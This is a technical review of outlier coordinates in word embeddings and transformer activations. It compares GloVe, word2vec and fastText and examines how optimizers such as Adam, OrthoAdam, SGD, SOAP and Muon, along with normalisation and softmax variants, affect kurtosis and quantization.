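The functional view therefore can't explain the concentration in a few coordinates in models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2 without a second cause. If that cause is the optimizer, a transformer trained with a rotation-equivariant update rule should still give its first token a very long vector, but the kurtosis across that vector's coordinates should be close to 3.

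## Whether word2vec and GloVe vectors have unusual coordinates

Word2vec and GloVe have no attention heads or normalisation layers, so any unusual coordinates in their vectors must come from training. A few coordinates in the released GloVe vectors stand out far more than they would after a random rotation, while word2vec vectors look randomly rotated.

### Coordinates do not repeat between runs

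If training gave coordinates a fixed role, the same words should have extreme values on some coordinate in every run. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, checked this by training two fastText models with 100 coordinates on the Russian Wikipedia. For each coordinate, Zobnin put the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest in one list, because the sign of a coordinate is arbitrary. Zobnin then counted the words shared between lists from the two models, and paired coordinates by this overlap instead of by their number.

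Zobnin then rotated each model to its principal axes and repeated the count. For the stronger components, the overlap was much larger than in the original coordinates, and matching components had nearly the same rank in both models. The weaker components have very similar strengths, so small differences between runs can reorder or mix them. FastText normally trains with plain SGD, as word2vec does, so we would expect this result from the symmetry argument, but we can't infer from it what happens in GloVe.

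In published Russian embeddings, the strongest principal components picked out groups such as function words, foreign words and surnames. Zobnin also defined a score for how well a coordinate fits the similarities between words. If xᵢₖ is coordinate k of word i's vector xᵢ, the score is

Σᵢⱼ xᵢₖ xⱼₖ (xᵢ · xⱼ)

Zobnin's interpretability score for coordinate k is high when similar words have similar values on that coordinate. Zobnin proved that the total score over all coordinates is the same after any rotation, so a rotation can raise the scores of some coordinates only by lowering those of others. Rotating to the principal axes puts as much of the total as possible on the first few coordinates.

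### Comparing runs requires a rotation

A word's nearest neighbours change much less between training runs than its coordinates do. In two word2vec runs that Rettenmeier compared, eight of the ten nearest neighbours of "momentum" were the same. This can happen because, as Zobnin shows, if the dot products between all pairs of normalised word vectors are almost the same in two runs, one set of vectors is almost a rotation of the other. Comparing the two vectors for "momentum" directly therefore mostly measures how differently the runs are oriented.

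The standard remedy is an orthogonal Procrustes fit, which finds the rotation Q that brings the vectors bᵢ of one embedding closest to the vectors aᵢ of the other by minimising Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − Qbᵢ‖². Since Q does not change any lengths, this is the same as maximising Σᵢ aᵢ · Qbᵢ. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of one d × d matrix:

Σᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ = USVᵀ
Q = UVᵀ

In *Closed Form Word Embedding Alignment*, Dev, Hassan and Phillips (2018) rotated a word2vec embedding onto a GloVe embedding trained on the same 4.57 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They scored each word pair in WordSim-353 by the cosine between one word's word2vec vector and the other word's GloVe vector. The rank correlation between these scores and human ratings was 0.064 before rotation and 0.625 after, close to the correlations for word2vec alone (0.659) and GloVe alone (0.623). For two GloVe embeddings trained on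 different corpora, rotation raised the correlation from 0.017 to 0.618.

Overfitting can't explain these gains. A rotation in 300 dimensions has 44,850 free parameters, and Dev and colleagues fitted it to 30 million coordinates, 300 for each of 100,000 words. They also fitted a rotation between English and Spanish embeddings on 5,000 translation pairs and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The nearest neighbour was the correct translation for 31.7% of the new words, compared with none before the rotation. The embeddings in each pair differed in method, corpus or language, so embeddings from two runs of the same program should match even better.

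A Procrustes fit makes runs comparable, but it replaces the axes of one embedding with those of the other. To find unusual coordinates, researchers have to look at each embedding in its own axes, or at the entries of Q. If two runs put the same strong component on a single axis, Q should have an entry near 1 or −1 linking those two axes. If the orientations are random, the entries of a 300 × 300 matrix Q typically have magnitudes around 1/√300, or 0.058, and rarely exceed 0.3.

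### Abnormal coordinates in GloVe

In *Less is More* (2016), Lee, Ke and colleagues make the most direct claim that GloVe has unusual coordinates. They tested whether the values of each coordinate in the Stanford group's released vectors follow a normal distribution across the vocabulary. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is based on the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the normal one. They removed every coordinate with a statistic above 41 or, if there was none, the two with the highest values.

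The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings before and after the removal. Version names give the number of training tokens in billions. WS353-rel contains the WordSim-353 pairs chosen for relatedness, MEN has 3,000 pairs and RG-65 has 65.

| Version | Coordinates | Removed | WS353-rel | MEN | RG-65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6B | 50 | 31 | 0.466 → 0.546 | 0.657 → 0.690 | 0.595 → 0.600 |
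| 6B | 100 | 56, 59 | 0.496 → 0.588 | 0.693 → 0.723 | 0.676 → 0.686 |
| 6B | 200 | 22 | 0.545 → 0.580 | 0.724 → 0.752 | 0.713 → 0.731 |
| 6B | 300 | 10, 277 | 0.573 → 0.608 | 0.749 → 0.769 | 0.770 → 0.766 |
| 42B | 300 | 7, 97, 225 | 0.571 → 0.745 | 0.744 → 0.811 | 0.817 → 0.811 |
| 840B | 300 | 10, 18, 141 | 0.644 → 0.716 | 0.805 → 0.827 | 0.770 → 0.759 |

Lee and colleagues used six lists of word pairs, and the score rose in 33 of the 36 combinations of version and list. All three declines were on RG-65, the shortest list. The gain was by far the largest for the 42B version, where deleting 1% of the coordinates raised the WS353-rel score by 0.174.

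The number of coordinates removed is a poor measure of how abnormal each version is. Two versions lost exactly two coordinates, the number the fallback rule removes, so it may be that none of their coordinates passed the threshold. The threshold may also be stricter for some versions than for others. The basic Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic lies between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 41 implies some rescaling. If Lee and colleagues multiplied the statistic by the square root of the sample size, as is common, a coordinate needed an unscaled statistic of 0.065 to count as abnormal in the 6B versions, which have 400,000 words, but only 0.028 in the 840B version, which has 2.2 million.

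The positions of the abnormal coordinates mostly differ between versions. Coordinate 10 appears in two of the three 300-coordinate lists, but if the positions were random, there would be about a 7% chance that at least two lists shared a coordinate. The variation in positions is consistent with any cause that treats all axes alike before training, including the optimizer.

Lee and colleagues did not report a control in which they removed random coordinates or rotated the vectors first. They also did not filter the word2vec vectors. They suspected that GloVe's parameters had not reached their best values, but left open which part of training produces the abnormal coordinates and what these coordinates represent.

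### Shares of the cosine similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel found that no single coordinate dominates word2vec or GloVe. They used the same two measurements as for transformers, which were each coordinate's share of the expected cosine similarity and the variance still explained after removing the top coordinates.

| | word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected similarity | 0.130 | 0.104 |
| Three largest shares | 3.1%, 2.3%, 2.3% | 10.5%, 9.6%, 9.5% |
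| Variance explained without the top coordinate | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| Variance explained without the top three | 0.993 | 0.954 |
| Variance explained without the top five | 0.988 | 0.930 |

Both models are far below XLNet's 99.6%, but a test of axis alignment should compare them with a random rotation, and the published shares are enough to do that. If every token's vector is scaled to length 1 and m is the average of these vectors, then coordinate i contributes mᵢ² to the expected cosine similarity of two independently drawn tokens, and the total is the squared length of m. Each coordinate's share is therefore the square of that coordinate in the unit vector along m.

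If that unit vector had a random direction in 300 dimensions, its squared coordinates would average 0.33%, and the three largest would typically be about 3.1%, 2.6% and 2.3%. Timkey and van Schijndel found almost exactly these values for word2vec. In GloVe, the three largest squared coordinates add up to almost 30%. The probability that a random direction has even one squared coordinate as large as 10.5% is less than one in 100,000.

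The variance figures support the same conclusion. If all 300 coordinates contributed equally and independently to the variation in similarity, removing five would leave about 0.983 of the variance explained. Word2vec loses slightly less than this simple model predicts, and GloVe loses about four times as much.

Timkey and van Schijndel's results are therefore compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. No coordinate dominates GloVe, but a few are much larger on average than expected by chance. Timkey and van Schijndel also used the 6B version with 300 coordinates, where Lee and colleagues' gains were among the smallest, so the effect could be larger in the 42B and 840B versions.

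### Outliers within a word's vector

Lee and colleagues tested one coordinate across many words, while Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, tested the coordinates of one word at a time. They treated each word's vector as a sample of 300 numbers and applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample could come from a normal distribution. The words came from nine similarity lists, and the vectors were the 840B version of GloVe, fastText vectors from Common Crawl and word2vec vectors from Google News.

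This test has a built-in control for rotation. The coordinates of a randomly rotated vector are Gaussian draws multiplied by a common factor, and the Shapiro–Wilk test ignores such factors. At the 5% significance level that Zhelezniak and colleagues used, an average of 95% of randomly rotated vectors should pass, whatever the original embedding looked like. (The share in any single rotation can differ somewhat from 95%, because all the words undergo the same rotation.)

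Between 92% and 98% of the word2vec vectors passed, depending on the list, again as expected under random orientation. Between 0% and 16% of the GloVe vectors passed. Zhelezniak and colleagues describe the typical GloVe vector as bell-shaped apart from a couple of very prominent outliers. These outliers are the strongest evidence that GloVe's axes are special, because a random rotation would remove them. They could well be the three coordinates that Lee and colleagues removed from the same version of GloVe, but Zhelezniak and colleagues do not give the outliers' positions.

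FastText falls between word2vec and GloVe. The share of vectors that passed the test ranged from 21% to 90%, and Zhelezniak and colleagues noticed that many frequent words failed clearly. When they averaged word vectors to represent sentences, almost none of the fastText averages passed, because nearly every sentence contains frequent words. However, a related paper, *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019), reports that most individual fastText vectors fail the test, as most GloVe vectors do. The two papers may differ because they tested different words.

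### Strong directions and strong axes

The improved similarity scores add little evidence that GloVe's axes are special, because methods that ignore the axes improve the scores too. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) subtracts the average word vector from every word vector and then removes the strongest principal components, three for word2vec and two for GloVe. Rotating an embedding first would not change the resulting similarities, since the average and the principal components rotate with it.

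Zhelezniak and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with a rank correlation. Cosine similarity is almost identical to the ordinary correlation between two words' coordinates, because the coordinates of each vector average close to zero. A rank correlation depends on the axes and uses only the order of the coordinates, so an extreme value counts no more than the highest or lowest rank.

All three groups used the 840B version of GloVe. The table gives their scores, multiplied by 100, before and after each change. The starting scores differ slightly between studies.

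| Word list | Three coordinates removed (Lee and colleagues) | Mean and two components removed (Mu and Viswanath) | Rank correlation (Zhelezniak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 | 77.0 → 75.9 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 76.2 → 71.0 |
| WordSim-353 | 71.2 → 76.4 | 73.8 → 76.8 | – |
| MEN | 80.5 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 81.8 | – |
| SimLex-999 | – | 40.8 → 45.0 | 40.8 → 46.0 |
| SimVerb-3500 | – | 28.3 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 34.3 |
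| Rare words | – | 46.4 → 52.0 | 46.2 → 52.8 |

The changes are similar in size, and all three methods lower the score on RG-65. A simple explanation is that all three weaken the same few strong directions, which distort the similarities. Mu and Viswanath found that the top two principal components largely track word frequency, so these directions may mostly separate common words from rare ones.

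If that is right, deleting coordinates helps because it weakens strong directions, and the axes matter only because those directions lie close to them. If the directions did not lie close to the axes, the deletion would hardly work. In a randomly rotated embedding with 300 coordinates, deleting three removes an average of 1% of the squared length of any given direction. Even deleting the three coordinates where that direction has its largest components would remove only about 8%. The large gain for the 42B version is therefore indirect evidence that the distorting directions lie mostly on the deleted coordinates. One could test this by rotating the released vectors at random, applying the same filter and checking whether the gain disappears.

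Word2vec has strong directions too. In Mu and Viswanath's measurements, its average vector has a length of 0.69, about 34% of the length of a typical word vector. GloVe's average vector has a length of 3.15, or 38%. When they removed the mean and the top components, word2vec's scores rose on all seven similarity lists they used, though usually by only about one point. Replacing cosine similarity with a rank correlation did not help word2vec, which makes sense if its strong directions are spread over many coordinates.

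Mu and Viswanath also compared how evenly the vectors fill the space. For each principal direction c of the embedding, scaled to length 1, they added up e^(c·v) over all word vectors v, then divided the smallest sum by the largest. The result would be 1 if all the sums were equal. It was 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe, so GloVe looks much less even. Part of the gap comes from length, however, because GloVe's vectors are about four times as long and the exponential exaggerates differences between long vectors. Because it uses principal directions, the measure doesn't depend on the coordinate axes.

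### AdaGrad as an explanation

The optimizers could explain the difference, since word2vec uses plain SGD and GloVe uses AdaGrad, which is not equivariant under rotation. This explanation is inferred from comparing finished embeddings, and none of the studies above varied the optimizer. The two methods also differ in their losses, starting values and output vectors, and the released embeddings were trained on different corpora.

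Some of these differences matter less because of the symmetry argument, which shows that GloVe's loss, corpus and summing of word and context vectors cannot favour an axis on their own. If the released vectors come straight from the published program, the remaining possible causes are AdaGrad and the cube-shaped distribution of starting values. Word2vec's word vectors also start in a cube but end up looking randomly oriented, so AdaGrad is the more likely cause.

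The loss and the corpus can still affect how strong a direction becomes, and AdaGrad might bring only very strong directions close to an axis. So the difference between the released word2vec and GloVe vectors does not measure the effect of AdaGrad alone.

It is also unclear how AdaGrad would concentrate a strong direction on three axes. Its separate scaling of each coordinate, like Adam's, tends to even out the coordinates, which by itself would spread the direction over many axes.

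FastText is another difficulty, since its frequent words have outliers even though it normally trains with SGD. This may be because some fastText models multiply the vector of each neighbouring word, coordinate by coordinate, by learned weights for its position in the text. These weights break the rotation invariance of the loss, so SGD could produce special axes too. If the Common Crawl vectors were trained without this option, something other than an adaptive optimizer can produce outliers.

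Zhelezniak and colleagues did not determine what causes the non-normality. They doubted that learning from neighbouring words causes it, because vectors trained in other ways also fail the normality test to some degree. That argument is weaker if those vectors started from a pretrained embedding, since they could have inherited its outliers.

A retraining experiment could settle the question. One would build a single table of word counts, draw Gaussian starting values and train GloVe to the same loss in three ways:

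- with ordinary AdaGrad
- with a version of AdaGrad that keeps one running sum per word, which is equivariant
- with plain SGD

One would also train skip-gram on the same text with SGD and with AdaGrad, and repeat everything with several random seeds. For each result, one would record the share of word vectors that pass the Shapiro–Wilk test and the largest share of the average vector that lies on any one coordinate, before and after a random rotation. One would also need to measure the length of the average vector and the strength of the top components, because an embedding without strong directions has nothing to align with the coordinates.

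If AdaGrad is enough to cause outliers, GloVe and skip-gram should both have them when trained with ordinary AdaGrad, and neither should have them without it. If only GloVe with ordinary AdaGrad has them, AdaGrad causes outliers only in combination with the strong directions that GloVe's loss produces. Outliers in the SGD runs would mean that the program breaks the symmetry somewhere else. Repeating the SGD runs with the original cube-shaped starting distribution would show whether that distribution alone can produce outliers.

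## Whether changing the optimizer removes the outlier coordinates

Researchers have retrained transformers with different optimizers, but have not yet done so with GloVe. Training a small transformer with SGD, or with Adam in randomly rotated axes, can remove almost all of its outlier coordinates. In most of the experiments, however, changing the optimizer did this only when combined with changes to the attention, normalisation or embeddings.

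### Rotating the residual stream during training

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter transformer whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause of the outlier coordinates with their single-gain model, which also skips the mean subtraction. This model performed as well as the ordinary one, and its coordinates had, if anything, heavier tails.

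Another possible explanation for the outlier coordinates was rounding. Computers store each coordinate with a limited number of digits, so adding 0.01 to 1,000 in a 16-bit format returns 1,000. A network might therefore benefit from keeping large signals on a few separate coordinates, where they don't cause small signals to be rounded away. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated all the weight matrices of the trained single-gain model. The loss tended to rise, but the increase was tiny compared with the loss of 3.02 nats and much smaller than the difference between random seeds.

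Rounding could still matter during training, so they also trained two models with rotations built in. In one, every layer reads the stream y through the same fixed random rotation R and writes back through its transpose:

y → y + Rᵀ W_out φ(W_in R y)

Multiplying both sides by R and writing x for Ry gives

x → x + W_out φ(W_in x)

Apart from rounding, this model is equivalent to an ordinary transformer. Its weights get the same gradients, so Adam takes the same steps, and x must develop just as an ordinary residual stream would, outliers included. The stream y is a randomly rotated copy of x. As expected, kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in y, while x, which the layers compute with, had tails about as heavy as the baseline's. The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weights and not the axes in which the program stores and adds up the stream. This is strong evidence against the rounding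 explanation but little evidence about Adam's role, since any cause tied to the weights' axes would give the same result.

In the other model, every read and every write had its own random rotation. The stream's kurtosis was again almost exactly 3, and this time the tails were also very small along the axes the layers compute in. Suppose each matrix tends to put a large signal on its own coordinate 17. With a shared rotation, these coordinates all correspond to the same direction in the stream, so the signals add up. With independent rotations, a signal of 30 on one matrix's coordinate 17 adds only about 30/√1,280, or 0.84, to each of the next matrix's coordinates. Elhage and colleagues concluded that a single layer has a small effect and that large outliers appear only when all the layers "collude".

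Both rotated models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, so a transformer does not need aligned outliers to train well.

The independent rotations also come close to testing Adam. A matrix W that reads the stream through a rotation R acts on the stream as the product WR. Adam scales the entries of W separately, so it effectively scales the product in rotated axes. But Elhage and colleagues never trained with another optimizer. They arrived at Adam by elimination, as the strongest axis-dependent operation left, and said that an unidentified mechanism could still be at work.

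### Replacing Adam with SGD

One way to test whether the optimizer causes the outlier coordinates is to train the same network with SGD, which is equivariant. One such test trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis in the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD and momentum. The SGD run reached the same loss but needed about 16 times as many steps.

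This result does not conclusively prove that Adam causes outliers. The test compares one Adam run with one SGD run, so it doesn't show how much kurtosis varies between seeds. The model is also more than 500 times smaller than the 6.7-billion-parameter models in which Dettmers and colleagues found outliers in every layer.

The larger problem is that the two runs differ in more than their dependence on the axes. Adam also makes relatively larger updates to parameters with small gradients, such as those of rare words, and it reaches the same loss by a different path in a sixteenth of the steps. Any of these differences could affect whether the network develops a strong direction. Without a strong direction, kurtosis would be near 3 even if the optimizer favoured certain axes. The lengths of the vectors would help to show whether the network lacks a strong direction or the optimizer favours no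 axes, but kurtosis doesn't measure length.

The comparison shows that a small transformer can reach the same loss with or without outlier coordinates, and that the choice of optimizer can determine whether they appear.

### Running Adam in rotated axes

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) devised a cleaner test in *From Attention to Activation*. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, assigns each weight array a fixed random rotation and runs Adam in the rotated axes, as Maes and colleagues did to study training speed. It changes only the axes in which Adam works and keeps Adam's momentum, adaptive scaling, step size and training schedule.

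Kaul and colleagues compared five optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. All five runs used a single-gain RMSNorm and a modified softmax. The two SGD runs were eight times as long as the others.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Mean kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
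| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 140 under Adam to 3, the Gaussian value, with almost no increase in perplexity. The two optimizers differ only in the axes they use, so the difference in kurtosis must come from the axes. RMSProp, which lacks Adam's averaging of the gradient, still produced outliers, so scaling each parameter separately is enough to produce them in this setting.

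Kaul and colleagues also found that the largest weights in the Adam-trained models were those that write to the outlier coordinates. This fits the speed measurements of Maes and colleagues, which suggested that the matrices where Adam's axes matter are those that write to the residual stream.

The modified softmax, called softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))

If three tokens all score −5, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of one third, while softmax-1 gives each about 0.007, so the head adds almost nothing. Softmax-1 is equivalent to the ordinary softmax with an extra token that always scores 0 and has a value vector of zero, so a head no longer needs a real token as an attention sink.

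The longer training runs tested the two changes separately. All of these models used the single-gain normalisation and had 130 million parameters.

| Model | Softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ordinary | Adam | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 | softmax-1 | Adam | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 | ordinary | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 |
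| GPT-2 | softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 | ordinary | Adam | 17.4 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2 | softmax-1 | Adam | 17.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2 | ordinary | OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama 2 | softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 and OrthoAdam act on different outliers. Softmax-1 lowers the kurtosis of the first token and leaves the other tokens unchanged, while OrthoAdam mostly lowers the kurtosis of the other tokens. This matches Sun and colleagues' distinction between massive activations at a few tokens and coordinates that are large at nearly every token.

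The Llama 2 results do not fit that pattern. OrthoAdam alone changed nothing there, but it removed nearly all the outliers when combined with softmax-1. The effect also depends on normalisation. In the shorter runs with softmax-1 and a separate RMSNorm gain for each coordinate, rotating Adam's axes raised the kurtosis from 230.4 with Adam to 380.9 with OrthoAdam.

It makes sense that the gains matter, because each one belongs to a single coordinate. It is harder to explain why the softmax matters, because it acts on attention scores, which do not depend on the axes of the stream. If OrthoAdam's rotations removed every preference among the axes, a single-gain model should have a kurtosis near 3 with either softmax. Elhage and colleagues came close to 3 with independent rotations. A few extreme first tokens would have been hard to notice in their averages, since one token in 1,024 with a kurtosis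 of 450 adds less than 0.5 to the mean, but a kurtosis of 170 at all the other tokens would have been obvious. So something in the OrthoAdam setup probably still distinguished the axes. For example, the rotations may not have mixed every group of weights.

With both changes, kurtosis was between 3.0 and 3.1 in GPT-2 models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and perplexity was about 0.1 lower than with the standard recipe. With the standard recipe, the first token's kurtosis was 820 in the smaller model and 1,657 in the larger one. Both values are about 80% of the maximum possible kurtosis, which is roughly the number of coordinates (1,024 and 2,048), so the higher figure does not show that the larger model concentrates its signal more.

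In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the first token's vector also became shorter. Its largest activation, averaged over the layers, fell from 56,798 to 182. A vector of 2,048 coordinates, none larger than 182 in magnitude, has a length of at most about 8,200, so the vector's length fell by a factor of roughly seven or more. Softmax-1 may account for much of this, since it removes the need for an attention sink.

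### Adam and the length of the vectors

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a toy problem, the optimizer affects more than where a large signal lies. Replacing Adam did not leave the first token with a long vector spread over many coordinates. Each sequence in the problem is a start token followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. The next character usually follows fixed probabilities that depend only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters, the correct continuation is a copy of the character before the trigger.

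Attention is useful only at the triggers, where transformers with one to three layers learned to attend to the previous character. Everywhere else, they learned to attend to the start token. Guo and colleagues argue that two tendencies reinforce each other in training. The more attention the start token receives, the more the gradient shrinks its value vector, and a smaller value vector makes the token a better place to put unused attention.

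The trained models reproduced three features of large language models: attention sinks, small value vectors at the sink, and a residual-stream vector at the sink that is much longer than the others. Replacing softmax with ReLU, which can give exact zeros, removed all three, while replacing Adam with SGD removed only the long vectors.

Rotation does not change a vector's length, so this effect of Adam is unrelated to axis alignment. Adam's scaling plausibly explains it. SGD's steps shrink as the gradient shrinks, but Adam divides by the gradient's recent size, so its steps can stay roughly constant. In the toy models, the length of the start token's vector grew linearly with training time, as expected from steps of constant size.

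Guo and colleagues only discuss the possibility that the same changes would work in large language models. If they do work there, kurtosis could be low after a switch to SGD for two reasons, since SGD may both produce a smaller signal and spread it over more coordinates. This is another reason to trust OrthoAdam over SGD as a test of the axes.

### Keeping Adam and changing the network

If Adam were sufficient to cause outliers, every transformer trained with it would have them. He, Noci and colleagues came close to a counterexample in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024). They first trained models of 130 million parameters with AdamW and several kinds of normalisation, placed either before or after each layer's computation. Outliers appeared in all of these models, and kurtosis was highest with the simplest normalisation, which has no learned gains.

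They then removed the normalisation layers. To keep training stable, they scaled down what each layer adds to the stream and normalised the queries and keys, which prevents attention from collapsing onto single tokens. These networks learned as well as ordinary ones, with both reaching a perplexity of 13.9 at 1.2 billion parameters. Outliers were far weaker without normalisation, even though the optimizer was still AdamW. Kurtosis still rose gradually during training, to about 20 at most.

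He and colleagues measure kurtosis differently from Elhage and colleagues. They first compute each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens and then compare the coordinates. Their scale runs from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to d, when one coordinate dominates. The definition leads to a useful identity. Let X be a table with a row for each of n tokens and a column for each of d coordinates, rescaled so that the average squared entry is 1. If F = XᵀX and T = XXᵀ, then

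n²d · kurtosis + Σⱼ≠ₖ Fⱼₖ² = Σₐᵦ Tₐᵦ²

The right side sums the squared dot products between all pairs of tokens. It is large when many tokens have similar vectors, and rotation does not affect it. The left side splits the same total into kurtosis and correlations between different coordinates. Rotation can shift the total from one to the other.

If two tokens both have the vector (√2, 0), the four dot products between tokens are all 2, so the right side is 16. Only the first coordinate is nonzero, so the kurtosis is 2, and the first term alone is 4 · 2 · 2 = 16. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns them into (1, 1). The coordinates are now equal, so the kurtosis is 1 and the first term falls to 8. The correlations between the two coordinates contribute the other 8.

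The identity explains how the network and the optimizer can both affect outliers. Anything that makes token vectors more alike raises the total, and the axes in which Adam works may affect how much of the total becomes kurtosis. A small total limits how much kurtosis Adam can produce. He and colleagues found that design choices that keep token vectors distinct during training also reduce outliers.

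He and colleagues also found that large adaptive step sizes contribute to outliers, and that optimizers which do not scale each parameter separately reduce them. One such optimizer, SOAP, runs Adam in axes computed from the history of the gradients and rotates the steps back. Because those axes rotate with the gradients, SOAP does not favour the network's own coordinates. In a model of about 125 million parameters trained with SOAP and the block without normalisation, converting the weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity from 14.71 to 14.87. With Adam and the ordinary block, perplexity rose from 16.00 to 63.4. That comparison changes both the optimizer and the architecture, so it does not show how much each contributed.

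*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that SOAP's main contribution to kurtosis growth can never exceed that of a coordinate-wise optimizer. The proof uses the same trade-off between kurtosis and correlation, but the application is image compression. Coordinate-wise rules also seem unlikely to be the worst case in general, because Adam's sign-like steps can make the entries of a vector more equal.

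### Similar directions and aligned axes

The right side of the identity is closely related to anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions. Adam can also increase anisotropy through a mechanism unrelated to coordinates.

A language model has one output vector for each word in its vocabulary. If h is the model's final state and pᵢ is the predicted probability of word i, the gradient for that word's output vector is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. The p's and the y's both sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, and plain gradient descent never moves the average output vector. Suppose the gradients of three words on one coordinate are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.7. Plain gradient descent's steps sum to zero, but Adam's first step moves every word by the same amount η, two of them down and one up, so the average drops by η/3.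 Over many steps, Adam can give all the output vectors a common component, which makes them more similar to each other.

Coupled Adam, a variant from 2025, addresses this drift. For each coordinate, it averages the running squared gradients over the whole vocabulary and uses the result for every word. The steps then cancel again, so the average vector doesn't move. But each coordinate still has its own denominator, so the optimizer still depends on the axes. Giving each word a single denominator for all its coordinates would make the optimizer equivariant under rotation, but the average vector would drift.

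Anisotropy and axis alignment therefore come from different parts of the same denominator. Differences between words cause the drift, and differences between coordinates cause the dependence on axes. Fixing one gives no reason to expect the other to disappear. (The cancellation is exact only if the model keeps separate input and output vectors, because input vectors receive gradients that don't sum to zero.)

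### Models trained with Muon

Muon is the most widely used equivariant optimizer for large language models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that a variant of Muon was used to pretrain Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. However, the embeddings in models trained with Muon are usually still trained with Adam.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six versions of a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Some versions had a single gain in each normalisation layer. Some had an extra learned matrix between the embeddings and the rest of the network. This matrix starts as a rotation and keeps the axes of the embedding table separate from those of the residual stream.

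| Weight matrices | Embeddings | Gains | Extra matrix | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | one per coordinate | no | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | one per coordinate | no | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | one per coordinate | no | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | one per coordinate | yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | single | no | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | single | yes | 0.04 |

Switching to Muon in the usual way, with Adam still used for the embeddings, lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using Muon for the embeddings as well lowered it by 80%. Outliers disappeared only when Park and colleagues combined Muon for the weight matrices with a single gain in each normalisation layer and an extra matrix that isolates the Adam-trained embeddings.

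This is expected from the symmetry argument, since a single part that depends on the axes is enough to break the guarantee. It also helps explain why Elhage and colleagues saw no benefit from a single gain. Adam still trained every matrix in their model, so the gains were only one of several parts that depended on the axes.

Park and colleagues did not train a model with Adam throughout, a single gain and the extra matrix, so we can't say how much of the final improvement depends on Muon. Such a model would probably still have outliers, given the results from Elhage and colleagues with a single gain and from He and colleagues without learned gains. Park and colleagues also tested only one model size.

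They then used the full recipe to train a model on a trillion tokens, and no outliers appeared at any point. Training took about 2% longer than with Adam. With 4-bit weights and activations, the model averaged 35.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5% for an Adam-trained model of the same size. However, rotating the Adam-trained model after training removes most of the difference in perplexity. With simple rounding to 4 bits, perplexity was 14,476 for the Adam-trained model and 45.9 for the model trained with the full recipe. With *QuaRot*, which rotates a model before rounding, the perplexities were 16.6 and 14.4.

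The model without outliers still had attention sinks. As the argument from rotation suggested, then, sinks do not require outlier coordinates. In the heads that produce sinks, large query and key values were spread over many coordinates in this model but lay on only a few in the Adam-trained model. Most tokens received strongly negative attention scores in the Adam-trained model, while scores in the other model were more balanced. Both patterns can direct attention to the first token because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

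Evidence on other matrix optimizers is less encouraging. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median one in networks trained with different optimizers. The ratio was highest with Shampoo, which passes the equivariance test. Comparing these activations with randomly rotated ones would show whether the large values are aligned with the coordinate axes. If they are, something other than the basic Shampoo update must cause the alignment, perhaps gains or parameters trained with a different rule.

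Among networks with more than 125 million parameters, those trained with Shampoo also lost the least accuracy when quantized (stored with fewer bits). But *Beyond Outliers* tested six optimizers on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that neither this ratio nor kurtosis predicted how well a network performs after quantization, so good performance at 4 bits can't replace measuring the outliers directly.

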